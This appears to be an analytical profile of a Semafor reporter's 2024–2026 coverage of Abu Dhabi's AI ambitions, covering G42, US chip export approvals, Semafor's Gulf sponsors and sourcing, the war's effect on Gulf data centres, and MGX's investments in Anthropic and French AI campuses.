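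In "Kelsey's view", Warner compared G42 with HUMAIN, its Saudi rival. HUMAIN aimed to have 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and six by 2034, and its chief executive had told Semafor that its existing data centres and those under construction were sold out. Warner wrote that the UAE was "going all-in on US-made chips", and that American companies would use or resell the computing power. Saudi Arabia also relied heavily on American technology, but had stayed friendlier with Chinese firms and had agreed that Lenovo, a Beijing computer maker, would manufacture servers in the kingdom.

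The capacity figures are not quite comparable. HUMAIN's six gigawatts was a company-wide target with a date, while five gigawatts was the planned size of a single site, for which Warner gave no completion date. Only the one gigawatt for Stargate had firm backing in Abu Dhabi.

"Room for Disagreement" again questioned demand. Reviews of OpenAI's GPT-5 had been mixed, technology shares were volatile, and the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee had written of a "sudden chill in the air". Demand was a reasonable concern for anyone planning to fill four gigawatts of capacity, but G42 also could not fill the campus without chips, and its supply depended on the US Commerce Department.

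### Left out, then cleared

G42 won licences to buy chips in 2024, but they did not determine how many it could buy later. Trump's administration scrapped the Biden-era export rules, and G42 had to persuade new officials. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) noted that some at the Pentagon doubted the company would ever cut all its ties with China. Semafor followed the dispute closely that autumn, although it is unclear whether Warner wrote the articles.

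In October the United States approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE agreed to make investments in return. Semafor called this a setback for the UAE's ambition to own the technology. G42's spokesperson replied that the company's "gold-standard" security would stop anyone from diverting chips to China. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst in New York, suggested the delay might be due to "bandwidth issues" in the administration, meaning it had too few people to handle the work.

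A week later Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, argued at a Semafor conference that the United States should court countries that might otherwise move towards China. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) quoted him as saying "I'd rather work with the UAE than with Spain," because Spain had used Huawei equipment in its intelligence systems. The article also said G42 was in "advanced talks" with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, and credited Semafor's earlier reporting. Warner's September article had been more careful, saying that only Google and Microsoft were ahead in the negotiations and that G42 was "looking to" the three chipmakers.

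Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that on 19 November the department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and the same number to HUMAIN. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Warner had contrasted an Emirati company committed to American technology with a Saudi one that had Chinese partners, but Washington treated them equally, so any greater loyalty on the UAE's part had not yet won it more chips.

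The chips were enough for the first phase of the campus. In Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025), Talal Al Kaissi, who had flown nearly a million miles between the two capitals to negotiate for G42, said the whole site would "require a lot more".

G42 (2025) welcomed the approval in a statement naming OpenAI as the customer for Stargate UAE and Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. Most of these companies had been part of the project since May. It is not clear whether Google, Meta, AWS or xAI has signed a lease since Warner reported on the talks. Construction has taken most of the time allowed for it. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were still expected to open before the end of the year.

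### The allegations and the ownership question in 2026

American senators attacked the chip sales in 2026 for reasons Warner's articles had barely mentioned. In February, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee called G42 a possible conduit for technology to China, and cited reported CIA warnings about its work with Huawei (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In another document, the committee's Democrats alleged that US intelligence officials had "reportedly caught" G42 providing American technology that improved China's missiles.

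The senators were repeating press reports and did not publish the intelligence. If the allegation is true, it weakens the argument that G42 had only a perception problem in Washington. It does not necessarily contradict the 2024 scoop, since G42 could have passed the technology on before it tightened its security.

The senators also object to financial ties between Sheikh Tahnoon and the Trump family. In July, Elizabeth Warren alleged in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) that Tahnoon had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Her statement came after the administration gave G42 access to advanced chips without a licence. Trump had denied knowing about the deal. Part of the relationship had been public for more than a year, because the newsletter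 that carried Warner's Khazna story also reported that MGX would use a World Liberty digital coin to pay for its stake in Binance.

Al Kaissi, by then chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, responded for G42's side. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that he called some of the commentary on the UAE's new export status inaccurate and argued that the status would make AI more secure. That argument does not answer the charge about missile technology in the past.

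The new terms let G42 buy as many advanced chips as it wanted but required it to become an American company within nine months, according to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. Reports differ on how it might do that. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, Bloomberg was reporting exploratory talks about selling a majority stake so that G42 could keep receiving chips after April 2027. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* relates those talks to the company's earlier concessions, each of which had won it only temporary permission.

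The 2024 scoop described how G42 had satisfied Washington by changing its hardware and its guards. Two years later, the issue was who should own the company. Selling a majority stake would give the United States more control than any monitoring system, but Abu Dhabi would lose much of what it wanted from G42, which was to own advanced AI itself.

### Unnamed sources and Gulf sponsors

Warner's two most important stories about G42 each relied on one unnamed person for the main claim. Business reporters often work this way, particularly in a country where officials rarely speak freely and employees have a lot to lose. The source for the licence story turned out to be right. The story about tenants is harder to check, because talks can collapse without any announcement, leaving a report of them neither confirmed nor disproved.

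Semafor's business ties to the region make the sourcing more important. Ben Smith, its editor-in-chief, told readers of the first newsletter that when he visited the Gulf, friends assumed he was raising money, and he was pleased to answer, "No, we're chasing the story" (Smith, 2024, *Pricey even for the Gulf*). The newsletter's first news item was about G42's chips. Neither that item nor the scoop mentions that G42 was one of the edition's launch partners. A sentence in each disclosing this would have let readers judge the connection.

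The ties have grown closer since. Gould (2026), in *Dictators Are Buying into Western Media*, notes that Badr Jafar, a Semafor investor, is also a special envoy of the UAE's foreign minister. In March 2026 Sergie interviewed Jafar for Semafor and ended by asking why it was "foolish to bet against the U.A.E." Semafor discloses the investment, but Gould argues that disclosure can make things worse by normalising an arrangement that ought to cause alarm.

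Semafor's replies to this kind of criticism have been general. In 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been Semafor's largest outside investor, Justin Smith said that no investor influenced its coverage, according to the encyclopedia entry *Semafor (website)*. He has also defended sponsored events, of which Semafor held 97 in 2025. In Web Summit's *The future of independent global news media*, he argued that an event that is instructive and breaks news is original journalism, whoever sponsors it. His argument defends the value of what people say on stage but doesn't address Gould's worry about which guests and questions are left out.

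Warner's articles contain no evidence that a sponsor changed them, and Semafor did report G42's setback in October 2025. But in both articles with a "Kelsey's view", the opposing argument is that demand for data centres might fall. The main argument in the Washington debate, that the UAE should not have the chips at all, does not appear there in either article.

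## War, investment and Warner's present position, 2026

Until 2026, the main threats to Abu Dhabi's AI plans in Warner's articles were a shortage of chips and a possible fall in demand for computing. War then put the data centres at risk too. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf. The targets included data centres operated by American companies, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute.

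OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE. Such American ties had reassured US officials, but they probably also made these sites more attractive targets for Iran, and G42's precautions against Chinese spies do not protect them from missiles.

Semafor Gulf's editor, Sergie, wrote in mid-March that air defences were stopping the vast majority of missiles and drones, and that restaurants and hospitals remained open (*Semafor Gulf and a golden age under fire*, 2026). A truce in April paused the fighting without ending the war. By September HUMAIN was "hardening" the defences of its data centres (Martin, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, 2026). In October an attack by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed force in Yemen, closed Riyadh's airport, and Semafor reported that the Gulf faced an economic contraction nearly as severe as that of the Covid pandemic.

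Alexander finished an optimistic paper on Gulf AI just before the war and then had to add a section on the damage. Alexander still expects the region to stay prominent, partly because Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage more than $5 trillion and collect large dividends even when government budgets are weak. That money would pay for repairs to data centres, but it may not persuade engineers to work there.

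### Power, skilled workers and rising costs

Warner took up that problem in Semafor on 12 May, reporting that chips were only one of the things holding back AI in the UAE. Paul Bloch, co-founder of the Californian data storage company DDN, also named electricity, suitable data centres and people who knew how to set up the systems. "It's all of it at once," he said. A G42 executive, whom Warner did not name, said the war was deterring skilled workers from moving to the country.

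The executive's remark is the more telling of the two, because G42 had a strong incentive to play the problem down. Alexander counts access to talent among the Gulf's advantages in AI, and much of that talent comes from abroad. Even if G42 gets all the export licences it wants, it can't use its chips until it has a building with enough power and people who can run it.

Bloch also estimated that a large data centre that cost $100 million to build five months earlier would now probably cost between $200 million and $250 million. Bloch blamed worldwide competition for resources, and the five months began well before the war, so the fighting in the Gulf can't be the whole explanation. The estimate is rough and comes from one supplier, DDN, which sells to G42 and benefits if customers believe that waiting will cost them more. Warner did not include a second estimate.

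Rising costs also cast doubt on the totals that developers announced earlier. Warner put the price of the five-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus at $30 billion in Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (June 2026). That is $6 billion a gigawatt, while Alexander puts the current rate at $10 billion to $20 billion or more. The $30 billion may exclude the chips or cover only part of the site.

### MGX's stakes in Anthropic and a French campus

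Abu Dhabi kept investing abroad as building at home became harder. On 1 June, Warner reported in Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) that MGX had joined a $65 billion fundraising round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. MGX had also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

Warner did not say how much MGX put into Anthropic, so the headline's claim of a larger stake is hard to check. When a company issues new shares, each existing investor's percentage falls unless that investor buys enough of them. If the $965 billion valuation includes the new money, the round created shares worth nearly 7% of the company, and MGX would have had to buy a proportional amount of them to keep its percentage.

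Warner also wrote that the UAE had more exposure to the private AI companies than any other Gulf state. Warner's evidence was that MGX had invested in three of the leading developers, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in two and HUMAIN in one. The amounts invested might give the same ranking, but Warner did not compare them.

Anthropic had at first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds, then changed its mind. Warner mentioned this in one sentence without explaining it, although the next lines suggest a reason. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, and few investors can help pay bills of that size. The original objection deserved more space because MGX's chairman also holds a security post.

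Two days later, Warner reported in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi doubles down on French AI with fresh deals* that MGX, the French AI developer Mistral, Nvidia and the state investment bank Bpifrance now planned three gigawatts across France, with a total investment of €7.5 billion ($8.7 billion). Mistral would be the main tenant. The sites would use France's largely nuclear electricity and a cooling system that needs no water. The four partners had announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris in May 2025, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX, Nvidia to build Europe’s largest AI campus* (2025).

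Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026) described "up to" three gigawatts only as a goal, and the partners had yet to choose the second site. By Alexander's range, three gigawatts would cost $30 billion or more, so the €7.5 billion is probably a first instalment.

The same article reported that Core42, G42's infrastructure subsidiary, would more than triple its computing capacity in Buffalo, New York, to 60 megawatts. Warner concluded that Abu Dhabi wanted to be an AI power abroad at least as much as at home. Neither project is enough to show that, because MGX has only a share of the French venture and 60 megawatts is small. Aligned Data Centres, the American company that MGX and its partners agreed to buy in 2025, is better evidence. Alexander puts its capacity at five gigawatts, as much as Abu Dhabi plans for its whole campus.

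### Altman's cancelled visit

During the war, Abu Dhabi's leaders were watching who visited them. In Semafor's Gulf newsletter of 22 April, Warner reported that some executives at a Washington conference had wondered whether to "show face" in the city. Orlando Bravo, founder of the investment firm Thoma Bravo, had gone and met Sheikh Tahnoon, and Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock had met the UAE's president. Warner noted that state media tended to cover such meetings well.

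In the 12 June scoop about Sam Altman, Warner wrote that technology executives were showing less public support. Altman had called off a visit planned for that weekend, which was to include meetings with Mubadala, G42, MGX and ADNOC. Warner had one source with direct knowledge for the cancellation and two for the planned meetings. Reuters relayed the news to investors the same day in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Was Expected To Visit Abu Dhabi This Weekend*, crediting Semafor.

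Warner said that the reason was unclear, but also that the war had made the visit uncertain from the start. Altman also put off a trip to Seoul that was due to begin that Sunday, for "personal reasons", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman postpones visit to Korea* (2026). The two stops may well have belonged to one journey, and South Korea was not under attack, so readers have good reason not to conclude from Warner's account that the war was the cause.

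OpenAI had also just filed its first papers for a stock market listing. Warner recalled that Cerebras, which listed in May, had faced delays because American regulators saw its ties to G42 as a possible security concern. She did not claim that this had influenced Altman. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that he did come to Abu Dhabi on 2 November and signed agreements with ADNOC, G42 and the government.

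### AIQ looks for American customers

Most of Warner's AI stories involve American technology going to the UAE, but Semafor's *AI energy firm born out of ADNOC and G42 eyes US* (22 June 2026) is about AIQ, a UAE company whose chief executive, Dennis Jol, wanted American oil and gas companies as customers. Warner had covered AIQ's launch in 2020, and it now belonged to ADNOC and Presight, a unit of G42.

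AIQ trained its models on 70 years of ADNOC's data. One of its tools works out which wells to shut off and which to pump. Others use security cameras to check that workers are wearing protective equipment, or shut down machinery before an accident. Jol said AIQ could adapt its products to whichever major AI platform a customer already used. Warner thought the timing might help, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted energy supplies and the UAE had left the oil producers' group OPEC, so producers wanted to raise their output.

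Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's AI for oilfields firm eyes global expansion* had already described an export plan in March 2025, when the possible markets included Albania, Angola and Kazakhstan. *Abu Dhabi's AIQ targets US and Canada for energy AI exports* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported Jol's North American ambitions in The National two months before Warner did. It also reported a $340 million contract from ADNOC. Warner named no foreign buyer. All the evidence that the products work came from Jol and concerned ADNOC, which is both a customer and a part-owner of AIQ.

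Semafor later corrected its article to state that AIQ had found 200 uses for AI at ADNOC. The first version probably gave the number as nearly 300, the figure in the summary on Warner's author page.

### Warner's subjects and job

On 23 June 2026, Semafor's author page listed 18 articles by Warner published since 12 May, or about three a week, and six of them were about AI.

| Subject | Articles | Examples |
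|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | Anthropic, the French campus, AI in operating rooms |
| Companies and jobs | 3 | Start-ups at Hub71, planned staff cuts |
| Finance and investment | 2 | Blue Owl's new office in Abu Dhabi |
| Aviation | 2 | A $5.1 billion hangar for Emirates |
| Health | 2 | M42's genetic database, Dubai's longevity authority |
| Trade | 1 | Food traders in a Dubai free zone |
| Culture and tourism | 1 | A Sphere concert venue for Abu Dhabi |
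| War and diplomacy | 1 | Canada's help for Americans without passports |

Only two of the six, on the bottlenecks and the French campus, are about chips or data centres, compared with one in September 2025. The other four are about who invests in AI, sells it or uses it. Warner also returned to older subjects, reporting in one article that the Emirati telecoms company e& was selling 12.5% of Careem Technologies back to Uber for $100 million.

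Six weeks is a short sample, and Semafor Gulf published other AI exclusives in 2026 that Warner may have written. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) returned to an idea Warner had reported on in September 2025, adding that a country's own laws would apply to the data it stored in the UAE. In February, Semafor's newsletter revealed that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would take account of local politics and limits on speech. Semafor's *Microsoft deepens AI ties with UAE to automate government work* (2026) covered the UAE's plan to hand at least half of its public sector work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

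Warner's employer expanded during the war. Its Gulf editorial team grew from eight journalists in January to 11 in early April, according to Arab News' *Semafor Gulf ‘doubles down’ on growth amid regional conflict, CEO says* (2026). Justin Smith expected it to become the third-largest newsgathering operation of any global news brand in the Gulf, behind Bloomberg and Reuters. Some staff, including Sergie, had temporarily left the region in March.

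On 2 April Semafor announced that its Gulf newsletter would go from three days a week to every weekday that spring (Keidan, 2026, *Semafor Accelerates Gulf Editorial and Commercial Presence*). In March, Sergie had already described it as running four days a week. A sign-up box on Semafor's site now offers it "every weekday", but the date of the change is uncertain.

The company also wanted more live events and hired two executives in Dubai to run them. One of them, Joanna Johnson, had led the events team at the Abu Dhabi Investment Office, a government agency. Smith said in April that further events in the region would wait until security improved. The first Semafor Gulf Live went ahead in Abu Dhabi on 18 June, and a photograph from it shows Warner with Jol. Warner seems to have interviewed Jol there, and the AIQ article came out of the session. Warner's job now includes stage interviews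 as well as articles and the newsletter.

According to Keidan's announcement, Warner is in Abu Dhabi, and the author page listed Warner as "Reporter" on 23 June. The AIQ article, published on 22 June, is the latest firm evidence that Warner worked for Semafor. The edition's front page still carried Abu Dhabi business stories on 26 October, but without the writers' names.
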